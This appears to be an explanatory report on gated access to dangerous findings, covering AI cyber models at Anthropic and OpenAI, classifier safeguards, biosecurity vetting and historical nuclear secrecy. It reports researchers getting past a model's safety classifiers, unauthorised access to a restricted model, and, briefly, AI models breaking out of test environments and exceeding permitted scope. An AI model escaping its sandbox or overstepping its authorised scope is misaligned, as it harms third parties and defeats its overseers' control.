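Anthropic said that by June the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) gives a later count of at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That total comes from some of the participants' own reports, and Anthropic did not break it down by severity or say what share had been repaired. The repair rate matters because an attacker who independently finds an unrepaired flaw can still exploit it. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching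 them.

Booz Allen, a consultancy, said that one analyst used the model to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. A US official said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems during an authorised test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the first day. According to Bloomberg, as relayed in Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, members of a private online group that hunts for unreleased models guessed where the model was hosted and used credentials linked to a person who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating possible access through a supplier's systems and said it had no sign of any effect on its own. tportal's *Anthropic priznao* adds that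 the group reportedly wanted to play with the model and had not used it for cybersecurity work. If the account is right, choosing the 50 partners carefully would not have kept the group out, because it relied on access that a contractor's employee already had.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, two months before Glasswing. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) begins with the difficulty of telling defenders from attackers by their requests. A request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker, so OpenAI's safeguards sometimes interrupted honest security work. Under the pilot, people who proved their identity would meet fewer interruptions, and teams that needed still more freedom could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

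In April 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and wanted objective criteria and automated identity checks to replace manual decisions over time.

By May users could have one of three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a flaw that was already public. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declined to write code demonstrating the flaw and offered safer help. For approved defenders, the same model wrote the demonstration but would not use it against a live system. These defenders also could not get help with stealing passwords or attacking other people's systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version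 for a smaller group who carry out authorised test attacks, built a tool that could use the demonstration against a live system.

OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills, their planned work and the account they will use. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI also considers an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is hard to measure and leaves more room for discretion than the talk of objective criteria suggests.

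Automated monitors look for suspicious activity. OpenAI also warned that it might limit access for customers who want it to keep no data, or who use its models through another company's platform, because it can see less of what they do. From June, individual users of the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing, and organisations could confirm that their own login systems did so.

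OpenAI published less about results than Anthropic did. It said that early testers had used GPT-5.5-Cyber to confirm serious flaws, and it promised details later. Its clearest figure is for a separate scanning product, Codex Security, which OpenAI says helped repair more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as shifting from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Glasswing members received a model that nobody else could use, while OpenAI's approved users mostly received permission to do more with a model already on sale. OpenAI said that the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could apply to OpenAI with an identity document, whereas Glasswing in its first months concentrated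 on obviously important organisations.

### One model in two versions

Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's arrangement in June 2026, when it released the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed.

Fable relies on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations for dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how this works in version 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. If someone asks Fable to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw), the classifier blocks the request and a weaker Claude model answers instead. The same happens with most biology research requests. Vetted biologists and security teams can apply for access to Mythos.

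The arrangement gives ordinary users a strong model for everything else, but the classifiers also block harmless work. In early testing, Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with the previous version, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. If both claims hold, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

Vetted users benefit mainly because safeguards don't block their requests. In Anthropic's own test of rediscovering 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Restricting these capabilities therefore depends heavily on the classifiers that block requests, and anyone who gets past them gains much of what vetting was supposed to protect.

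### The export-control order on Mythos 5

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's classifiers within days of its release. The bypass let them use the model to look for software flaws and produce exploits, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Amazon's warning reached the White House, and on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls.

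Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the order barred all foreign nationals from the two models, even those who lived in the United States and worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American hospitals and power companies.

Two weeks later the department let Mythos 5 return to a list of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Nordqvist (2026), in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, reported that more than 100 organisations were expected to be included and that the government had not publicly explained how it was choosing them. The permission also covered those organisations' and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, but Anthropic was still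 working to restore Mythos 5 to more of its Glasswing partners.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them before others found them. It added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in most cases, and admitted that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to models that could affect national security, and information about successful attempts to get around its safeguards.

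The disagreement over the danger was never settled in public. Anthropic maintained that most of its models could find the same vulnerability and that the researchers had not used any ability unique to Mythos. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it was right, the order took a useful tool away from everyone while doing very little to limit attackers.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, objected to the use of export controls. People around the world can use a frontier model while it stays on American servers, so it is unclear what has been exported. The same body of law obstructed the plan to share the H5N1 details in 2012, against the wishes of the officials involved, whereas in 2026 the government used it deliberately to deny foreigners access.

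Anthropic may not have been the only company affected. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* reports that in late June the government also told OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to trusted partners.

### Access to results without access to the model

In August Anthropic began offering some of Mythos's outputs to people who could not use the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a suggested repair or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. This approach resembles code-only access to biological data.

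Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos without passing the vetting for it, through Claude Security, a product that scans their code, lists its flaws and proposes repairs. Security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way. A list of flaws would also be useful to an attacker, so the scheme depends on customers scanning only their own code. It also does not help people whose work requires open-ended experiments, such as those who test a company's defences by attacking them.

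### Anthropic's three tiers

For those people Anthropic enlarged its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October 2026. Until then the programme had given vetted security teams fewer interruptions on weaker models, while Glasswing gave selected organisations Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The tiers differ in which safeguards remain, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, sets these terms:

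| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing, such as professional certificates or published findings | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work that the Red Team tier blocks |
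| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None |

An independent researcher shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and confirms that it has certain security controls, which in the two higher tiers include background checks on staff. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, and a firm that wants to serve clients has to apply again for each service. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or election interference.

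Anthropic sometimes refuses applicants for reasons that have little to do with their honesty. An October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* says Anthropic considers the legal environment where an organisation operates, including the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A respectable company may therefore be unable to qualify because of where it operates, whatever documents it sends.

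The US government helps review every new application for Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier without a new review for current models. The government's role in deciding who gets access has thus outlasted the June order. Whether it should have that role is a separate question from whether the arrangement works.

Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, and by default human reviewers can examine activity that the automated systems flag. However, organisations that already had an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can keep it. Anthropic plans to address this by running its automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, Anthropic will have less information if one of these organisations misuses the model.

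### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI had meanwhile become more restrictive with its most capable models. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety rules. The version that went on general sale in September refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

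In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that only selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for authorised attack work, could use it at first, and that the rest of the tier would get access within weeks. Early users included Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. OpenAI checks whether the model's actions match the user's permissions, and by default it accepts automated requests only from approved networks.

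Some safeguards concern the model's own behavior. OpenAI's models had broken out of test environments that summer and attacked outside systems, so vetting the user was no longer enough. In OpenAI's tests without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber exceeded its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, according to IBTimes Australia.

OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Reports differ on what it found in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. IBTimes Australia describes working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux's core, 588 of them previously unknown. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), TechCrunch instead reported 948 potential issues and patches for them. Outsiders had verified little of this by the release.

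By late 2026 the two companies' schemes looked much more alike than they had in April. Anthropic had begun to admit individuals after an identity check, and OpenAI was giving its strongest cyber model first to a short list of customers.

### Complaints from defenders left out

Glasswing had no Indian members at first. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies should be included because they maintain code used around the world. The June expansion reached India, but Anthropic did not name the recipients, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced in November that it had access to Mythos 5.2. It did not say which tier it was in or who at the company could use the model.

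Nasscom's argument has some force. A flaw in a program that an Indian company maintains also endangers the program's users in Europe and America, so excluding the company weakens defences there too.

Other people have access but complain that it is too limited. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage because attackers can download openly available models and remove the safeguards. How serious the disadvantage is depends on how capable those models are compared with the restricted ones, and the gap may be different for finding a flaw than for exploiting it.

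## How well does vetting keep out people who would misuse a finding?

A gatekeeper can confirm an applicant's identity, employer and lack of a criminal record. Other people have recorded these facts, and they are fairly hard to fake. The gatekeeper can also ask why the applicant wants the finding, but mostly has to take the applicant's word for it, even if a referee or a research protocol makes the answer more credible.

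A gatekeeper needs to know whether an applicant will misuse the finding, and no database contains that information. An applicant planning a first crime has the same clean record as an honest one. An honest applicant may also decide to misuse the finding years later, and since nobody can make her forget it, the gatekeeper's judgement has to stay right for as long as the finding is dangerous.

### A worked example

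Suppose that 10,000 people apply to read a dangerous finding and that ten of them would misuse it. If vetting refuses 90% of the misusers and 5% of the honest applicants, it stops nine misusers and admits one. It also refuses about 500 honest people, so fewer than 2% of the people it refuses would have misused the finding.

If the laboratory draws only 200 readers at random from the roughly 9,491 people who passed, the expected number of misusers among them is 200 divided by 9,491, or about 0.02. If it drew them from the original applicants without any vetting, the expected number would be 0.2.

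| Expected misusers admitted | No limit on numbers | 200 people drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 10 | 0.2 |
| Vetting | 1 | 0.02 |

Vetting cuts the risk about tenfold whether the group given access is large or small, and choosing the small group cuts it about fiftyfold with or without vetting. Either measure can also make up for weakness in the other. If vetting caught only half the misusers, the expected number of misusers among 200 readers would rise to about 0.1, and the laboratory could bring it back to 0.02 by admitting only 40 people. A smaller group also reduces the risk of accidental leaks, which this calculation doesn't include.

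In practice, gatekeepers admit people who are skilled enough to use the finding, not a random sample, and a skilled misuser can do more harm than an average one.

The assumed error rates are also optimistic. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) repeats an earlier calculation for a hypothetical lie-detector test with the same numbers, ten spies among 10,000 government employees. If the examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 loyal employees fail, eight of the ten spies pass. The Council concluded that no available test is accurate enough to identify such rare people without making one of these errors. It also warned that screening can make an organisation complacent. For example, an employer that starts giving applicants an honesty test may remove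 its security cameras, and theft may then increase.

### What the FBI checks

The United States has vetted biologists on a large scale since 2003. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins such as anthrax and ricin. Anyone who wants to work with these must first undergo a security risk assessment by the FBI. The programme is an imperfect guide to vetting readers because it controls materials rather than findings, but its applicants are much the same people who would ask to see a hazardous biology paper.

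The assessment is a records check. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) explains that applicants submit fingerprints and a form, and FBI staff then search criminal, immigration, military, mental health and counterterrorism databases. Staff look for 11 legal grounds for refusal and have little discretion. The grounds include a conviction or indictment for a serious crime, illegal drug use, unlawful presence in the country, involuntary commitment to a mental institution, a dishonourable discharge and suspected links to terrorism. For a Top Secret clearance, investigators also interview referees and former spouses. But the FBI searches some terrorism databases that clearance investigators did not routinely use, and in 2003 it rejected a Defense Department request to exempt 400 employees who already had clearances.

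Few applicants fail:

| Period | Cases | Refusals | Successful appeals | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004 | 12,982 completed, including 1,080 withdrawn | 72 | 6 of 20 | Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General |
| Total reported in 2009 | 31,349 applications processed | 192 | 22 of 58 | National Research Council |
| 2024 | 4,210 approvals | 18 | 0 of 4 | Federal Select Agent Program |

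About half a percent of applicants were refused in each period. Of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions and three used illegal drugs. None of these refusals concerned terrorism, nor did any of the 72 in the first two years, although one of those 72 applicants had been classed as an agent of a foreign power.

NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) took such a low rate as a sign that universities and companies weed out unsuitable people before they apply, or that the prospect of an FBI check deters them. The National Research Council thought that the check might equally be too lax, and that nobody could tell without knowing how many dangerous people had applied. The Council's caution seems right, because the refusal rate measures the share of applicants who fall into the legal categories,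 and those categories may have little to do with who would misuse a pathogen.

Reports of security problems inside the laboratories would be better evidence, but there are few of them. In 2024 the programme referred 14 security matters to the FBI. Nine concerned missing material; eight of these were record-keeping problems, and in the ninth the material was found. This is reassuring about theft, but such reports would not reveal someone who took only knowledge from the laboratory.

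### Insiders who passed

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The spores infected 22 people, five of whom died, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case*. In 2008 the US government concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself that summer as prosecutors prepared charges, so no court tested the evidence, and the Federation of American Scientists' essay *Dual Use Research* calls his involvement unresolved.

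Congress created the FBI's assessment in response to the anthrax letters of 2001. Before that, the Army's own checks had failed to stop Ivins. A federal judge authorised a panel, made up mainly of psychiatrists, to review the case, and it found that he had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978. Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports the panel's view that this history should have disqualified him from the clearance he needed for his job in 1980. According to CBS News' *Panel*, he left the treatment off his medical forms, and background investigators did not follow up the clues he did give.

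An Army officer gave CBS News different dates, saying that the Army had granted Ivins a clearance in September 2004 and that periodic reinvestigations became compulsory only in 2009. If the 2004 date is right, the Army cleared him after the FBI had discovered a problem with his evidence. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* reports that by April of that year agents knew that samples he had submitted did not come from the flask they had asked about. He kept his access to the laboratories until November 2007, four years after FBI approval became compulsory.

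The FBI's criteria would probably not have excluded Ivins on mental health grounds. Voluntary treatment does not count against an applicant, and the involuntary hospitalisation that the panel described came in July 2008. Lawfare reported that the panel thought his history should have kept him away from dangerous pathogens altogether. The National Research Council found little evidence that any particular mental illness makes someone more likely to become a bioterrorist, so a general ban on people with psychiatric histories would exclude many honest researchers. It would also give applicants with such histories a reason to leave them off the form, as Ivins did.

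The panel concluded that Ivins wanted revenge on imagined enemies and hoped to rescue his anthrax research. An investigator vetting him in 1980 could not have discovered the second motive, because he had not yet begun that research.

Vetting can fail even when the record contains a warning. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had fled to Britain, joined the British atomic bomb project in 1941. The British security service had reports of his communist past but discounted them and cleared him, and the Americans relied on that clearance when he came to work on their bomb. He passed its secrets to the Soviet Union and confessed in 1950.

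A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972 with a limited security clearance, and his employers let him see secret uranium enrichment designs that the clearance didn't cover. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he offered his help to Pakistan's government, and in 1975 he left the Netherlands with the designs. A stricter check in 1972 might have found nothing, because India's test, which seems to have prompted him, had not yet happened.

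Checks based on past offenders can also go out of date as motives change. The National Research Council cites a study of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007. Money was the only motive for 74% of those who began spying in the 1980s, so investigators who had learned from those cases would have looked for debts. Among those who began after 1990, money was the only motive for one person, and divided loyalties were the only motive for 57%.

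### What changed after the Ivins case

After the government named Ivins, several official reviews examined whether biologists needed more extensive vetting, modelled on the personnel reliability programmes used for nuclear and chemical weapons. These programmes can include psychological, drug and lie detector tests, checks of medical records, and interviews with referees. NSABB advised against imposing one nationally because it found very little evidence that the extra tests identify dangerous insiders, and it feared that talented young scientists would choose less intrusive fields. It also thought that isolating pathogen researchers from their colleagues might make an insider attack more likely.

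The government instead shortened the gap between checks. FBI approval used to last five years and now lasts three. By 2009 the FBI had also begun checking approved people against its databases about every six months. It also gets an automatic notice when one of them is arrested and fingerprinted.

In January 2010, a federal working group urged concentrating controls on the most dangerous pathogens, according to Tradeline's *Biosecurity Working Group Releases Select Agent Report* (2010). Federal rules adopted in 2012 require institutions that hold Tier 1 agents, the group with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, to assess the suitability of staff before giving them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. By the end of 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions held Tier 1 agents.

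Repeated database checks can catch changes in a person after admission only if those changes leave a record. The National Research Council hoped colleagues would notice the others. It cited research suggesting that few insiders act on impulse, and that most show signs of trouble first, which untrained colleagues are likely to miss. One of its models was an airline pilots' union whose trained volunteers deal confidentially with pilots who seem unfit to fly. The Council wondered whether scientists would report a colleague as readily if the report might lead to a criminal investigation.

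Studies of attackers start with people who attacked and look back for warning signs, but many people who become angry or withdrawn at work never harm anyone. A manager who acts on such signs therefore faces the same problem as the gatekeeper with 10,000 applicants. A mistake can do less harm, however, if the manager first offers help rather than imposing a permanent ban.

### Tying AI answers to verified users

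An AI company has even less to go on than a laboratory, because an anonymous user can claim any purpose. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed tying a model's answers to facts about the user that are harder to invent. It works as follows:

1. The company and outside experts sort sensitive topics into categories according to risk.
2. They choose a check for each category. In biology, basic knowledge might need none, gene-editing protocols an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins an official biosafety certificate.
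3. As the model writes an answer, a classifier determines which category it belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and explains how to get it. When the classifier is unsure, the system may answer but log the exchange for review.

Refusing such questions by default is meant to stop people from splitting a plainly harmful request into innocent-looking ones. A user would need a genuine credential as well as clever wording to get the answers.

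Wybitul estimates that an identity check would have a one-time cost of less than $2 per user. A crude classifier that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries, while one existing safety filter mistakenly refuses roughly 0.5%. If a company asks for verification only when it would otherwise refuse to answer, honest users can only gain.

Those figures show that the scheme would impose little burden overall, but they are much weaker evidence that it would keep misusers out. The 0.85% is an average over all users, and a virologist might face the check many times a day. Nobody had tested any of the proposed ways of sorting answers into risk categories, and one of them, which would confine each sensitive topic to its own part of the model, existed only in theory. An identity check doesn't reveal intention, and Wybitul claims only that it would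 deter some people and leave a trail for investigators. A biosafety certificate doesn't reveal intention either, since it shows only that its holder is trained to handle pathogens, as Ivins was.

A company that offers verification to anyone who asks also loses the protection of keeping the group small. At the rates in the worked example, a million applicants would include 1,000 misusers, and vetting would admit 100 of them. The cyber programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble Wybitul's proposal, but they keep their most permissive tiers small.

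### Licensing researchers

A licensing system would vet individual scientists, wherever they work. Elisa Harris, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, supports licensing for the most dangerous biological research. She and colleagues there published a plan in 2007 that would require scientists and laboratories to have a national licence for such work, and independent reviewers to approve each project before it began. Applicants would have to show technical competence and safety training, and have nothing in their past that made them unsuitable.

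The case for licensing people is largely that materials, equipment and knowledge are hard to control. Harris points out in *Dual-Use Threats* that microbes multiply, so counting the samples in a freezer achieves little, and that most microbes can be found in nature. The equipment has spread to many countries and to amateurs who work outside any institution. Scientists share knowledge in conversations, emails and conference posters as well as published papers. A licensing body could at least know who was doing the work, and could revoke the licence of a scientist who broke the rules.

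People apply for a licence only if they know they need one. Harris describes an Australian team that was trying to control mice with contraceptives and unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. A licensing rule based on the purpose of the research, or on danger to people, could easily have missed that project. A national licence also has no force abroad, unless other countries set similar standards and trust each other's checks. That trust can be misplaced, as it was when the United States relied on Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

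### Who gets left out

The Federation of American Scientists essay objects that nobody can say what makes a scientist "responsible". It compares a prize-winning, Harvard-educated professor with a spotless record to a man who has published nothing important and committed a misdemeanour in his first year at university. Most gatekeepers would choose the professor, but the two men's records don't show which of them is more trustworthy. If gatekeepers treat prestige as evidence of good character, they will keep admitting people from established institutions and gain little security.

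Applicants from poorer countries may be asked for a certificate that does not exist where they live. US law bars citizens of countries that it lists as sponsors of terrorism from access to select agents, regardless of their own conduct, unless they are permanent residents. A conviction also bars an applicant permanently.

By 2009 the FBI had reversed 22 of its 192 refusals on appeal, so at least 11% were wrong under the law's own rules. Only 58 people had appealed, and some of the other refusals may also have been mistaken. At that time an appeal could correct only factual errors. The National Research Council wanted officials hearing appeals to consider the circumstances too, such as how long ago an offence took place, as officials already did for security clearances.

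Published criteria are another safeguard. Anyone can read the FBI's 11 grounds and work out whether they are likely to pass, and officials have little room to favour their friends. But clear rules can still be unfair, and someone planning misuse can learn from them what to avoid.

Checks by an applicant's own institution can draw on what colleagues have learned from years of working with her, which is more than any database offers, but they don't help applicants without an institution. For people who cannot get the usual certificate, Wybitul suggests working with regional authorities and approving individuals manually in the meantime. This would help, but it would bring back some of the discretion that published criteria are supposed to remove.

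None of these remedies helps applicants who pass vetting but are excluded by the limit on readers. In the worked example, vetting turned away about 500 honest applicants, while the limit of 200 readers turned away nearly 9,300 people who had passed. Those who passed have no error to appeal against. A lottery would treat them equally, but a gatekeeper filling 200 places is more likely to choose people whose names he recognises.

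## How long can a restriction hold?

Restricting a dangerous finding can fail because an insider leaks it, an outsider rediscovers it, or others infer from the silence where to look. A gatekeeper can reduce leaks by vetting insiders and keeping their number small. But the gatekeeper may never have heard of the people who could rediscover the finding, and tighter secrecy can make the silence easier to notice.

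### A simple model of leaks and rediscovery

Suppose N insiders know a finding, each leaks it at a rate of λ a year, and outsiders rediscover it at a rate of ρ a year. The chance that the restriction still holds after t years is then exp(−(Nλ + ρ)t), and its expected life is 1/(Nλ + ρ) years. The rates add because either a leak or a rediscovery ends the restriction.

The figures below are illustrative. They set λ at 0.001, so that about one insider in a thousand leaks each year.

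| Insiders (N) | Rediscovery rate (ρ) | Expected life | Chance of lasting five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 a year | 1.4 years | 3% |
| 20 | 0.5 a year | 1.9 years | 7% |
| 200 | 0.05 a year | 4 years | 29% |
| 20 | 0.05 a year | 14 years | 70% |

When ρ is 0.5 and there are 200 insiders, outsiders end the restriction in about seven cases out of ten, so excluding 180 of the insiders extends it by only six months. When ρ is 0.05, insiders are more likely to end the restriction, and excluding the same number extends it by about ten years. A gatekeeper therefore needs a rough estimate of how soon outsiders will reach the finding before deciding how many people to admit.

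The model assumes that both rates stay constant, that insiders leak independently, and that a single leak or rediscovery ends the restriction completely. None of these assumptions is quite true. Insiders who leave still know the finding, so if a group of 200 replaces 40 members a year, 400 people will know it after five years. Leaks can also happen in clusters.

An outsider who rediscovers a finding may also keep quiet about it. In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and decided to tell nobody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, think it plausible that other physicists did the same. A restriction survives this kind of rediscovery, but one more person could now end it, and that person has signed no agreement. When war broke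 out, Rotblat concluded that the public interest now favoured telling colleagues, and by this account he started the British atomic bomb project.

### The unilateralist's curse

Rotblat acted out of concern for the common good, and many people who release a finding may have the same motive. Bostrom and colleagues argue that when several people can each release a finding alone, it will be released too often, even if they all mean well. They call this the unilateralist's curse. Each person judges whether release would do more good than harm, and each judgement contains some error, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

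Suppose ten people hold a finding whose release would do more harm than good. Each judges independently and has a 5% chance of mistakenly deciding to release it. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. With 20 holders, the chance of release is about 64%.

In their general model, each holder's estimate is the true value of release plus a random error. If p is the chance that one holder wrongly gets a positive estimate, the chance that at least one of N holders does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With normally distributed errors, and a true harm equal to one standard deviation of the error, p is about 16%, and with four holders the chance of release is about 50%.

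This happens even if nobody is biased towards release. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest one tends to be too high, and it gets higher as the group grows. Economists call the same problem in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

The hydrogen bomb is one of the paper's examples. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the weapon, but thought undermining nuclear secrecy was worth that risk.

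The curse also works in reverse when any one person can block an action. Conjecture makes a project public only if every member of the project agrees, so the most pessimistic member decides, and some harmless findings will probably stay secret too long.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a person who could act alone becomes more reluctant to do so, by just enough to cancel the bias. People who have the finding might first share their data and reasoning with each other, which may settle the disagreement. But people who rediscover a finding often don't know who else has it, and discussing it may spread it.

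A holder who cannot consult the others can still allow for their likely judgments. If nine equally competent people would decide against release, a tenth who favors it has probably overestimated its benefits. In one version of the model, the true value of release varies about as much as the errors in estimating it. In that case, a lone holder should release if their estimate is positive, but each of two holders should require an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four an estimate above 1. This approach requires each holder to guess how many others there are and reason like a good statistician, which the paper concedes is often unrealistic.

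The remaining remedy is to keep one's own opinion but defer to the group when acting. Holders can follow existing laws and customs, take a majority vote, or act as they think a majority would have voted. Voting works extremely well when people err independently. In the ten-person example, the chance that six or more make the same mistake is then about three in a million. But real colleagues read the same papers and trust the same experts, so a majority can be wrong far more often than that.

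Following the majority can also suppress people who are right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people cleared to read them presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among those people would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people whose contemporaries opposed them.

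They answer that people may remember dissent more readily when it turned out well, and that the voters could include outsiders who might have favoured Ellsberg. They also argue that the curse could be real even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far. Scholars in past centuries may have deferred so much to authority that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. Modern scientists win prizes for originality, so they may no longer need that correction.

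Widening the vote on a restricted finding is difficult because outsiders cannot vote without learning at least roughly what the finding is. The insiders aren't neutral either, since a gatekeeper chose them and may have preferred people who approve of secrecy. A vote among insiders protects well against one rash optimist, but much less against a mistake that most of them share.

### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

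In 1939 a group of physicists tried to keep a finding among themselves, and a single laboratory was able to defeat the plan.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution, began thinking in 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that reacts sets off others. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) explains that they thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and that they found secrecy alien to science.

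News of uranium fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939 and made a chain reaction much more plausible. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that physicists might have to stop publishing if fission released neutrons, the particles that could keep a chain reaction going. He said he would send a cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

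By then the Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to hold them. Fermi disliked the delay but said he would accept the majority's wish, which is roughly what Bostrom and colleagues would recommend.

On 31 March the New York group cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would keep submitting papers so that journals could record who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and a group in Washington agreed to hold back its future papers.

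Joliot's team replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, and within two days Joliot told Szilard that he would publish. The French had learned that an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium in February. But those neutrons were a side effect of fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction.

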